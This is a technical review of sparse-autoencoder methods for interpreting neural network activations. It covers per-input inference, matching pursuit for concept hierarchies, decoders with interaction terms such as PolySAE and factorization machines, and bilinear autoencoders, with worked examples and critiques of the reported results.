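The theorem shows that a one-step encoder can't exactly recover every possible combination of features, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are on typical inputs. Earlier researchers had proved that such an encoder can identify the active features with high probability if the codes are random and its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders that have several layers or refine their answer repeatedly.

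### What per-input inference recovers

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They compared the standard encoder with an MLP encoder, which has an extra hidden layer, and with methods that optimise the code for each input. They scored each method by the mean correlation between each true feature and its matching latent.

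When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder, so the standard encoder's form limits it even when it doesn't have to learn a dictionary. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods were given the true dictionary but not the codes, per-input optimisation scored highest, and the MLP beat the standard encoder by nearly 10%.

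The results changed when the methods had to learn the dictionary too. Per-input optimisation with a dictionary from a standard autoencoder did about as well as that autoencoder's own encoder. Sparse coding, which also optimises each code during training, scored more than 10% higher. The MLP's latents were only slightly better than the standard autoencoder's, but the MLP and sparse coding both learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one.

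O'Neill and colleagues also trained autoencoders with about 17,000 latents on GPT-2 small. The MLP version had a slightly lower normalised error than the standard one (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). To judge interpretability, they had GPT-4o explain each of 500 latents, then had a second copy use the explanation to predict which texts would activate the latent. The median F1 was 0.83 for the MLP version and about 0.6 for the standard one. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, with a higher error of 0.070, but the team had not optimised its implementation for data on this scale.

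One reason to prefer the weaker encoder is that a stronger one, like a powerful nonlinear probe, might extract features that the network itself can't use. O'Neill and colleagues answer that activations result from many layers of computation, so a one-step encoder is too restrictive. Their interpretability scores don't resolve the disagreement, because a latent can match its description perfectly whether or not the network uses it.

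### New combinations of familiar features

Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders did worse than linear probes when the test data differed from the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't count against superposition, because both methods can fail on new combinations of features.

The three directions in a plane show how a probe fails. Suppose strengths lie between 0 and 1, and the probe is used to test whether the first feature's strength s₁ is above 0.5. In the training data, the first feature occurs with the second, and the second with the third, but the first never occurs with the third. A probe perpendicular to v₂ is unaffected by the second feature and, suitably scaled, returns s₁ − s₃. In training, s₃ is zero whenever the first feature is present, so comparing the probe's output with 0.5 always gives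 the right answer.

On the new combination, s₁ = 0.9 and s₃ = 0.6 give a reading of 0.3, and the probe returns a false negative. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the inputs on which s₁ is above 0.5. The correct boundary has a corner at 0.5v₁, so no straight line can match it. The same boundary is flat in the original space of three strengths, but it bends when the network compresses three features into two dimensions.

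Compression also matters at realistic sizes. For a million features with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. An activation with 4,096 dimensions falls between these two figures.

In their main experiments, they generated data with between 50 and 10,000 features and withheld all combinations of the first feature with half of the others. They then tested whether each method's latents could predict the first feature's strength on those combinations. Their per-input method was FISTA, which repeatedly adjusts all the coefficients to reduce the error and shrinks them towards zero. With the true dictionary, it was correct about 97% of the time for every number of features, so the activations contained the information needed for the prediction.

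FISTA can also learn its own dictionary by alternately updating the codes and the atoms. With up to 500 features, this version was right 92% of the time, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 features, the correlation between its latents and the true features fell to about 0.3. The autoencoders did not consistently outperform the probe at any size, and with 100 features they did worse than the probe regardless of how much training data they received.

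To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was limiting recovery, the team kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, which searches more carefully for a combination of atoms. Recovery hardly improved, because a better search can't find the true features if the atoms point the wrong way. The atoms had about the right lengths, but their cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 depending on the type of autoencoder.

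How these autoencoders were trained may explain some of the failure. The ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated about 90% of their latents, and only about a tenth of the active ones matched features that were present. They were much less sparse than the autoencoders researchers usually try to interpret, so better settings might have given better dictionaries.

FISTA's advantage on real activations was small. In Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used each method's latents to classify texts from eight datasets. FISTA with its own dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, a probe on the raw activations 95.6%, and a TopK autoencoder 94.6%. In Pythia-70M, the scores were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%, in the same order. These results show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 latents. They don't show that it handles new combinations of concepts in language, because the tests did not withhold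 any combinations.

### Why a better encoder may come too late

O'Neill and colleagues trace the problem to the encoder and recommend a more expressive one, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace it to the dictionary and recommend better ways of learning it. Their experiments agree on the main point. Per-input inference works very well with the true dictionary, but adds little to one that a standard autoencoder has learned. (Researchers have also tried per-input inference on the Gemma Scope dictionaries, using an algorithm called gradient pursuit.)

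Both explanations can be right, because an autoencoder learns its encoder and dictionary together. Training adjusts an atom only on inputs where its latent is active. If the encoder activates the wrong latents, training fits their atoms to the wrong inputs, and replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't correct them. This would explain why O'Neill and colleagues obtained better dictionaries by using an MLP or sparse coding from the start.

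Better inference during training is still not enough in large problems. With 5,000 features, the FISTA dictionary's directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true directions. O'Neill and colleagues did not run into this problem because their tests of dictionary learning used far fewer features. They also tested on the same kinds of combinations as they trained on, so their results provide little evidence about the failure that Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied.

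### Choosing atoms one after another

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces an autoencoder whose encoder uses matching pursuit, so each choice of atom depends on the earlier ones. The encoder chooses the atom with the largest dot product with the activation and uses that dot product as the latent's value. It then subtracts the atom's contribution and repeats this on what is left. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it does not recompute earlier coefficients.

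They designed it for hierarchies of concepts. Park and colleagues had found that language models tend to store a parent concept and its children along perpendicular directions, while the directions of siblings can overlap. Suppose the parent and three children have these atoms:

animal = (1, 0, 0)

dog = (0, 1, 0)

wolf = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

fox = (0, 0.6, −0.8)

A text that contains "animal" at strength 1 and "dog" at strength 2 has the activation (1, 2, 0). The table shows each atom's dot product with the activation, and then with what remains of the activation after matching pursuit selects "dog".

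| Atom | Whole activation | After subtracting 2 × dog |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0 |
| wolf | 1.2 | 0 |
| fox | 1.2 | 0 |

When a single pass uses these atoms as its encoder directions, ReLU wrongly activates all four latents, and TopK with k = 2 keeps "dog" and one of its siblings but misses the parent, "animal". Matching pursuit selects "dog" with coefficient 2 and then "animal" with coefficient 1, which are the correct atoms and coefficients. If the parent were stronger, matching pursuit would select it first and still find the same atoms.

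A one-step encoder could learn directions that differ from the atoms, but with a threshold of zero, none would isolate "dog". The dog vector is the sum of the wolf and fox vectors divided by 1.2, so any direction whose dot products with wolf and fox are both zero or negative also has a zero or negative dot product with "dog". A higher threshold can isolate "dog" only if the strongest wolf or fox is less than about 1.7 times as strong as the weakest dog.

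Costa and colleagues tested autoencoders on a larger hierarchy of 20 artificial concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders learned child atoms that pointed partly along the parent's direction, a form of absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents and children apart but pushed siblings away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but it also made errors when they overlapped heavily.

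On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the new autoencoder explained more variance than the others at the same sparsity. Taking more steps never increased its error, whereas changing k after training can make a TopK autoencoder worse. In CLIP, which represents both images and captions, standard latents mostly responded to one or the other, while many of the new autoencoder's latents responded to both. The results for language models are preliminary.

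Matching pursuit can also assign the wrong strengths when overlapping features occur together. If a text contains "dog" at strength 2 and "wolf" at strength 1, it first assigns 2.6 to "dog", because part of the wolf vector points the same way. It then assigns only 0.64 to "wolf". As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, matching pursuit never revises a coefficient or drops an atom chosen by mistake, while FISTA keeps adjusting all the coefficients together. They also included a matching-pursuit autoencoder in their tests on withheld combinations, where autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe.

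## Features that change each other's effect when active together

Even a perfect encoder may not be enough if the features don't simply add. In a standard decoder, each active latent contributes its value times a fixed atom, whatever else is active. If a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent are both active, the decoder adds their scaled atoms in the same way whether the text is about Starbucks or a film star drinking coffee. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that a linear decoder therefore needs either a separate latent for Starbucks, which hides its component features, or the two general latents, which don't distinguish the company from a star and coffee that happen to appear together.

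### A product of two features

Suppose a network stores two features with strengths z₁ and z₂ along the directions d₁ and d₂, and adds a third vector whose size depends on both:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + c·z₁z₂·d₁₂

The last term is an interaction term, scaled by c, that is zero when either feature is absent. How an ordinary autoencoder handles it depends on the direction of d₁₂.

If d₁₂ lies outside the plane of d₁ and d₂, one more ordinary latent is enough to represent the interaction. For example, if the three directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and c = 1, strengths of 2 and 3 give the activation (2, 3, 6). A dictionary with these directions as its atoms reconstructs this activation exactly, with latents of 2, 3 and 6. The encoder doesn't have to compute the product, because the network has already stored it along its own direction.

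So an additive decoder can represent this interaction, but the dictionary loses the link between the compound and its parts. The third atom is perpendicular to the other two, and the decoder doesn't record that 6 is 2 times 3. A reader would see three latents, perhaps labelled "star", "coffee" and "Starbucks". They might notice that the third is active only when the first two are (the kind of pattern that Bhalla and colleagues use to group latents), but they would have to work out the multiplication themselves.

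The result is different if d₁₂ lies in the plane of d₁ and d₂. We can then write it as a·d₁ + b·d₂, and the activation becomes

x = z₁(1 + ca·z₂)·d₁ + z₂(1 + cb·z₁)·d₂

Two atoms reconstruct this exactly, but each latent depends on both features. With c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0, feature strengths of 2 and 3 produce latents of 5 and 3. If the second feature disappears, the first latent drops from 5 to 2, although the strength of the first feature hasn't changed. A negative interaction can hide a feature, as when ca = −1/3 and z₂ = 3, which makes the first latent zero for every value of z₁.

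A reading of 5 is misleading only if the network uses the original 2 elsewhere. The word "very" might raise the strength of "hot" from 2 to 5, and later layers might respond to the 5. In that case, 5 is the strength that matters, and 2 is only an intermediate value from an earlier layer. The reconstruction is exact whether or not the reading is misleading.

An interaction therefore increases the error only when the autoencoder has too few latents, or too low an L0, to give each product its own atom, so the number of products matters.

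### The cost of compound latents

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. If every pair had its own direction, no practical dictionary could include them all. A network presumably uses far fewer, but even one pair in a thousand would add about 134,000 latents, eight times the size of the original dictionary.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes one way a network could create so many directions. The network could combine two vectors by multiplying every entry of the first by every entry of the second, then compressing the resulting table to the size of one activation. If both vectors are sums of features from the same m features, the result is a sum over m² ordered pairs of features, each pair with its own direction.

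The dictionary would then contain many narrow versions of the same concept. For example, the paper notes that the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions in general. Compounds are also rarer than their parts, so training might find latents for "inspiring" and "architecture" but not for "inspiring architecture".

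These arguments are conjectural, as the paper acknowledges, and the evidence that networks combine features by multiplication is mixed. A study of CLIP produced largely negative results, while another study found signs of such combinations in recurrent networks. Networks can also combine features more simply, by passing the second vector through a fixed matrix, which moves its features to new directions, and adding the result to the first. This code can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" without products. All the contributions still add, and a dictionary needs only 2m atoms, one for each feature in each position. Attention layers, which copy information between tokens, do something similar.

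### Compounds that are only sums

A sparse autoencoder can learn a latent for Starbucks without the network having an interaction term. As with the coloured shapes, a limit on active latents favours an atom along d₁ + d₂ even if the star and coffee features contribute only that sum.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such sums. They trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, treating each atom as an activation. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and uses about four of them for each atom. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E.

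The researchers tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an atom's parts and asking it to choose the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each part with its nearest match from a small dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the atoms only slightly less well. Larger dictionaries therefore seem to combine some concepts that smaller ones represent separately.

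The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, so we can recover some of the links between compounds and their parts from geometry alone. For example, it can find d₁ and d₂ in an atom that points along d₁ + d₂ + d₁₂. The other 45% may include directions like d₁₂ that belong only to the compound, but it also includes anything that four meta-latents are too few to describe. An atom along d₁₂ alone wouldn't contain d₁ or d₂, so a meta-SAE couldn't link it to them.

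*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses the same idea to discourage compounds during training. The meta-SAE trains alongside the main autoencoder, whose loss gains a penalty for each atom that increases as the meta-SAE reconstructs the atom more accurately. The penalty is proportional to exp(−e²/σ²), where e² is the squared error on the atom. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' on/off activity by 7.5%. It raised the average score on a test of automatic explanations from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%.

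One of the original latents was active on both meanings of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too". The new autoencoder had a latent for each meaning, but this didn't make them easier to explain: they scored 0.68 and 0.17 on the explanation test, while the original scored 0.73. Results on the larger Gemma 2 9B are preliminary. The penalty also discourages only atoms that are sums of other directions. It doesn't push the autoencoder to remove an atom that represents a true product along its own direction, or to reveal the product's parts.

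### A decoder that multiplies latents

PolySAE keeps the standard encoder and puts the products into the decoder:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the usual one, with an atom aᵢ for each latent. The second adds a vector bᵢⱼ for each pair of latents, scaled by the product of their values, and the third does the same for triples. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero, the decoder is ordinary. In the earlier example, this decoder could reconstruct (2, 3, 6) with only two latents, and a reader could see from the pair's vector which two features produced the 6.

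Storing a separate vector for every pair would take more than 100 billion numbers, even for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Koromilas and colleagues therefore have all the pairs share a small set of output directions. A matrix U first turns the latents z into a shorter vector p = zU, with 768 entries for GPT-2 small. The decoder then computes

y₁ = C₁(p₁, …, p₇₆₈)

y₂ = C₂(p₁², …, p₆₄²)

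y₃ = C₃(p₁³, …, p₆₄³)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are learned matrices, and the reconstruction is b_dec + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃. Squaring produces the pairwise products. If an entry of p is z₁ + z₂, for example, its square is z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². Training also keeps the columns of U perpendicular to one another and of length one, so that they don't duplicate each other.

This adds only about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters, but it greatly restricts the interactions. The vectors for all 134 million pairs are mixtures of the same 64 columns of C₂. The researchers consider this restriction useful because it encourages interactions that recur across many pairs. The squares also include z₁² and z₂², which change how one latent's contribution grows with its own value, so part of the quadratic part's effect is not an interaction between latents.

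### Better latents, but not better reconstructions

The team trained standard and polynomial autoencoders on four language models with three sparsity rules (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka). Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. To measure how well single latents match concepts, the team used six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews. For each class, they chose the latent whose average value differed most between examples inside and outside the class, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. The table gives the F1 score, in percent, averaged over the three sparsity rules.

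| Model | Standard | PolySAE | Gain | Squared error of PolySAE, by sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | higher in 2, lower in 1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | higher in 2, equal in 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | higher in 1, equal in 1, lower in 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | higher in 2, lower in 1 |

F1 rose by about 8 points on average, but by much less on Gemma-2-2B, the largest and newest of the four models. The gains on that model were 0.7 points with TopK, 4.6 with BatchTopK and 4.7 with Matryoshka. Scores on some tasks fell, such as review sentiment with BatchTopK, which dropped from 71.1 to 56.4. Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the results give little reason to expect large gains on bigger models.

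PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. It had a higher squared error in seven of the twelve comparisons, a lower one in three and the same in two. Cross-entropy recovered stayed within 0.003 of the value with a standard decoder. A standard decoder is a special case of PolySAE, so if missing products caused much of the error, adding them should have reduced it. Either the products account for little of the error, or they need more output directions than PolySAE provides. In a test on GPT-2 small, more directions didn't help.

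Higher F1 without better reconstruction could mean that the products capture the effects of context, leaving each latent to represent a more general concept. Koromilas and colleagues favour this explanation. But part of the gain may have nothing to do with interactions, because PolySAE also changes the linear part of the decoder, which now passes through U. In their ablation on GPT-2 small, making the columns of U perpendicular raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.9 without adding any products. All three decoders in that ablation were polynomial, so it doesn't show how well a linear decoder with the same U would have done.

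Some of PolySAE's advantage also comes from limiting the classifier to one latent per task. When the classifier could use five, the standard autoencoders improved more than PolySAE in nine of the twelve comparisons. Adding these improvements to the single-latent scores reduces PolySAE's average advantage from about 8 points to 5.5. On Gemma-2-2B with TopK, the standard autoencoder then scores higher, at 84.6 compared with 77.6 for PolySAE. The standard autoencoders often held the same information, but spread it over several latents.

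### Do the products represent compounds?

To find out what the interactions represent, the team compared the length of each pair's vector in the GPT-2 small decoder with how often the two latents were active together, and found a correlation of only 0.06. For a standard autoencoder, the correlation between co-occurrence and the covariance of the latents' values was 0.82. The team concluded that PolySAE's interactions reflect composition rather than how often latents occur together.

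The low correlation shows that the interactions are not just a record of which latents occur together. But random interactions would also have a correlation near zero, so the low correlation isn't evidence that these interactions are meaningful. Some strong interactions may even be accidental, because the shared matrices assign a vector to every pair, including pairs that never occur together in the training data. The 0.82 is also a weak baseline, since covariance largely measures how often two latents are active together.

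The examples are more persuasive, though uneven. Latents for "star" and "coffee, tea" interact strongly on the word "Starbucks", as do those for "DNA, genetic" and "mod, mods" on "genetically-modified". Other interactions pair a word ending with a topic, such as "ers" with "administration" in "administrators". For "Starbucks", the most relevant standard latent was for Apple and Google. The researchers count this as a failure to represent the compound, but that latent does identify Starbucks as a company, which the words "star" and "coffee" don't.

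To check more pairs, they took the 10,000 latents with the most total activity, which form about 50 million pairs. Of these, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of them from 0 to 1, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9.

However, the rating doesn't isolate the interaction. GPT-4o-mini received the words that most activate each latent and sentences in which both latents were active, then rated how strongly each sentence matched the concept that the two latents imply together. A sentence could score highly because both concepts are present, even if the vector for the pair were meaningless. Rating pairs with weak interactions the same way would show how much this matters, but the paper gives no such comparison.

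Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 small by adding the two latents' ordinary atoms, aᵢ + aⱼ, to its activations. They did not add the vector for the pair, which would have tested that vector directly. They tested 27 compounds with 12 prompts each. With the atoms for "Canada" and "oil", a prompt about a controversial pipeline led to "Keystone XL". The target word moved up the model's ranking of possible next words in 230 of the 324 cases and down in three. PolySAE's atoms did better than a standard autoencoder's on 21 of the 27 compounds.

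This is evidence that PolySAE learns useful ordinary atoms, but the steering did not use the interaction terms. If anything, the success of a plain sum suggests that adding the parts is often enough to produce the compound in GPT-2, perhaps because later layers compute the combination. The comparison also favours PolySAE because the team chose the compounds from PolySAE's own list of interactions.

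### A separate code for combinations

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) makes a broader claim, called the dual-encoding hypothesis, that a network uses the same activation to store both which concepts are present (their identity) and how they combine (their integration). For example, "surprise" might combine with "birthday" to produce joy, but with "diagnosis" to produce anxiety. On this view, a polysemantic neuron may be computing a relationship between two concepts, rather than responding to both because the network lacks space to represent them separately.

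To test the hypothesis, Claflin added a factorization machine to a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 latents, trained on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. A factorization machine makes predictions from its inputs and their pairwise products without needing a separate weight for each pair. Here it has a linear part, Σ zᵢwᵢ + b, and a part for products. In the product part, each latent has a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers, and the machine computes

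½[(Σ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σ (zᵢvᵢ)²]

separately for each of the 300 coordinates. If two latents contribute 2 and 3 to a coordinate, the result is ½(25 − 4 − 9) = 6, their product. With more latents, it is the sum of the products of all pairs. Subtracting the squares removes terms that depend on a single latent, which PolySAE keeps. A small MLP then converts the 300 numbers into a contribution to the activation.

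In the sequential version, Claflin trained the autoencoder first and then trained the factorization machine to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This lowered the error by 23.4%. In the joint version, Claflin trained the two together. The error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an autoencoder alone, a reduction that Claflin gives as 41.3%.

Most of the improvement comes from the linear part. In the sequential version, products made up only 4.5% of the correction, or about one percentage point of the 23.4. For the joint version, Claflin used Wes Gurnee's KL divergence test, which measures how far the model's predictions shift when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The linear part alone reduced the excess divergence by 50.9%, and adding the products raised this to 51.9%. The products also raised the improvement in cross-entropy from 25.7% to 26.2%.

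Claflin emphasises that the product part achieves about a sixth of the total KL improvement with 3% of the parameters. This more favourable figure comes from using the products without the linear part, where they reduce the divergence by 8.6%. When the linear part is present, it already provides nearly all of this reduction. Claflin acknowledges the overlap and suggests that most feature computation may be of low order. This fits the PolySAE results, in which products did not reduce the error overall.

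### What the linear part adds

The linear part may not need a factorization machine. If it receives the same latents as the decoder, we can combine the two:

Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢwᵢ = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ + wᵢ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary decoder with atoms dᵢ + wᵢ and the constant b added to b_dec. It can represent everything the decoder and the linear part represent together, so a large gain from the linear part suggests that the original atoms were not the best ones for those latents, or that joint training produced a better encoder, and is not evidence for a second kind of code.

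In the sequential version, the atoms were not the best possible because Claflin trained the autoencoder with 1,024 active latents but used only the 250 strongest for this comparison. Training had fitted the atoms to much larger groups, so refitting them for smaller groups should help. The correction lowered the error from 0.367 to 0.281, still about twice the 0.136 that Claflin reports for the full autoencoder.

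The baseline for the joint version has an error of 0.275, about twice the 0.136 of the better of Claflin's standard autoencoders, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the two numbers use the same scale, the joint model's error of 0.162 is also worse than 0.136. Training used only 5 million tokens, whereas Koromilas and colleagues used between 300 and 500 million. After so little training, a standard decoder may still have been far from its best atoms, and a second matrix working alongside it could have helped it learn them faster.

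The joint model also has more parameters. Claflin puts the added components at about 32% of the 496 million total, roughly the size of a second decoder. A fairer test would add each wᵢ to its atom, remove the products, and compare the result with a standard autoencoder trained until it stops improving.

Claflin's other evidence for two codes is that the latents of the joint model fall into two groups. One group has small weights in the autoencoder and contributes more through the factorization machine, while the other has larger weights and contributes more directly. This pattern could arise without two codes, because when the outputs of two matrices are added, training can divide an atom between them in any proportion, and a latent with a small share in one will tend to have a large share in the other.

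In a final experiment, Claflin tested whether the products affect what the model writes. Claflin trained another autoencoder on the product part's internal numbers and wrote sentences that were formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. From 7,500 units, Claflin selected one whose activity differed strongly between the four kinds of sentence, and set it to various values. This changed the model's scores for words such as "therefore", "devastated" and "totally" by amounts that depended on the combination of formality and emotion, not just on each separately (p = 0.027).

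This is the most direct evidence in either paper that an interaction term influences a model's output, but it comes from a few short word lists and one unit chosen from thousands. The texts that most activated such units also did not indicate what the units meant, often showing only the word "that" or a closing bracket. Claflin tested one layer of one 3-billion-parameter model, and neither this work nor PolySAE appears to have been independently replicated.

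## Dictionaries of quadratic forms, and the limits of flexibility

PolySAE multiplies latents together after the encoder computes them. A bilinear autoencoder instead multiplies the activation's coordinates together, so a single latent can respond to a whole plane. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, extended the method and applied it to the newer Qwen 3.5. They wanted dictionary entries that represent manifolds directly, which would avoid dilution and the need to group latents after training.

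### Reconstructing products

The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, a table of the products of every pair of entries in x. For x = (3, 1), the rows of the table are (9, 3) and (3, 1). Each latent has a symmetric matrix W of the same size, and its value is

z = xᵀWx

This multiplies each entry of the table by the matching entry of W and adds up the results. For example, a W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) gives 9, and one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives 3 + 3 = 6. Such an expression is a quadratic form. The decoder uses the same matrices as its atoms and estimates the table as z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …. The estimate is still a sum of fixed atoms, but each atom is a table rather than a direction.

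With 1,024 numbers in an activation, the table has over a million entries. Dooms and colleagues avoid writing it out by expanding the squared error:

‖Σ zᵢWᵢ − xxᵀ‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

Here K gives the overlap between each pair of matrices, and we can compute it from the short vectors that make them up. Training one of these autoencoders takes about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

The encoder has no threshold, so it doesn't set latents to zero and L0 doesn't apply. Instead, a penalty encourages each latent to take large values on only a few tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on the overall scale of a latent's values, so it doesn't cause shrinkage.

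### One latent for a whole circle

Suppose x lies on a unit circle, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The table compares an ordinary ReLU latent with two quadratic ones.

| Angle of x | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(w₁·x) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (w₁·x)² | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum in the last row is constant around the circle. Its matrix has rank 2, so it depends on two independent directions. The sum is r² at a distance r from the origin, which means it measures how much of the activation lies in the plane.

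A latent whose value is constant on the circle can't distinguish one point from another, so on the weekday circle it would have the same value for Monday and Thursday. To find the day, a reader would have to project the activation onto the plane that W identifies. With this latent alone, the decoder's best estimate of xxᵀ is the same table for every point, with rows (½, 0) and (0, ½), which misses half of the squared size of xxᵀ. Reconstructing every point exactly takes three latents, because a symmetric two-by-two table has three free entries. Dooms and colleagues write that a circle needs only one rank-2 latent for the kind of capture that Bhalla and colleagues describe. That latent specifies the plane but not a point's coordinates within it.

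### Atomic, composite and quadratic latents

Dooms and colleagues compare three versions of the autoencoder, which differ in the matrices they allow.

| Version | Value of a latent | Boundary of the region where it exceeds a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | one square, (w·x)² | two parallel planes, with high values beyond either |
| Composite | a weighted sum of a few squares | an ellipsoid if all weights are positive, a hyperboloid if the signs differ |
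| Quadratic | any quadratic form | any surface that a quadratic equation describes |

With weights of opposite sign, a composite latent such as (w₁·x)² − (w₂·x)² is large when the activation has a lot of the first direction and little of the second. The paper describes the sum of two squares as a detector for both directions together. But the sum is 4 if the two projections are 2 and 0, and also if each is √2, so it can't tell one strong feature from two moderate ones. A latent that requires both directions would use their product,

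(w₁·x)(w₂·x) = ¼[((w₁ + w₂)·x)² − ((w₁ − w₂)·x)²]

which is a composite form with one positive and one negative weight. Composite latents can therefore detect when two features occur together, like the pairwise terms in PolySAE.

The composite version has 8,192 latents that share 16,384 basic products. Only 0.1% of the possible weights can be non-zero, so each latent uses about 16 products on average. Each basic product multiplies two projections, (l·x)(r·x), where l and r can be different directions, so even the trained atomic latents can have rank 2.

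### What squaring discards

The activations (3, 1) and (−3, −1) have the same table of products, so no quadratic latent can distinguish x from −x. The full table loses only this overall sign. For example, (3, −1) gives a different table because two of its products are −3 instead of 3. But a single atomic latent also loses the sign of the activation's projection onto its direction, so it responds equally to positive and negative projections of the same size.

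Dooms and colleagues regard this as an advantage if the two ends belong to one concept, since an ordinary autoencoder would use two latents for it. It is a disadvantage if the ends store unrelated features, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Dooms and Gauderis show an example from a real model, one of four subspaces they plotted without hand-picking. One side contains words such as "world" and "international", and the other contains "believe", "think" and "feel". They suspect that these words share a subspace without any deeper connection.

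The 2026 paper also proves that atomic latents are exponentially more selective than linear ones on random high-dimensional inputs, but the proof uses the same numerical threshold for both. A squared projection exceeds 0.5 only if the projection is above 0.71 or below -0.71, which is a much stricter condition than exceeding 0.5. If we square the threshold too, the atomic latent is active exactly twice as often as the linear one, because it also responds to large negative projections.

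### Reconstruction in Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained the three versions on the even-numbered layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, using about 8 million tokens. The quadratic version consistently had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. They conclude that composite latents capture structure that atomic ones miss, and that multidimensional geometries are common in language models.

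The ordering is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each version can represent everything the more restricted ones can, so we would expect its error to be lower. Composite latents could also lower the error even if every feature were a single direction. If two features have strengths 3 and 1 along perpendicular directions, the table contains their squares, 9 and 1, and their product, 3. With 32 active features, there are 32 squares and 496 products of pairs. An atomic dictionary needs more latents for these products, while a composite latent can combine the squares and the product of two features that often occur together.

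The team also trained a standard TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents. Its error isn't directly comparable, because it reconstructs x rather than xxᵀ. To compare them, the team computed the table x̂x̂ᵀ from the TopK reconstruction. If x and x̂ both have length one and the squared error on x is s, the squared error on the table is

S = 2s − s²/2

An error of 0.2 on x becomes an error of 0.38 on the table, so the correction roughly doubles small errors. The team used an exact version of the formula that doesn't require x̂ to have length one. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders had a lower error than TopK in most layers and versions.

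The correction puts the errors on the same scale, but the comparison still favours the bilinear autoencoders. Unlike the TopK autoencoder, they were trained to reconstruct xxᵀ and can use all their latents on every token. When Dooms and Gauderis added a TopK rule to a bilinear autoencoder, it needed more than 500 active latents to compete with the others. A reconstructed table also usually doesn't correspond to any single vector, so it can't simply replace the activation in a test of cross-entropy recovered.

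### Five dimensions and unstable latents

At layer 18, five dimensions describe most composite latents well, and many need only one. The unrestricted quadratic latents had high rank, so the low dimension depends on the limit on the mixing weights. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that this structure appears only when training requires it. Matrices of about five dimensions can reconstruct much of the table, but this doesn't establish that Qwen stores its concepts in five dimensions.

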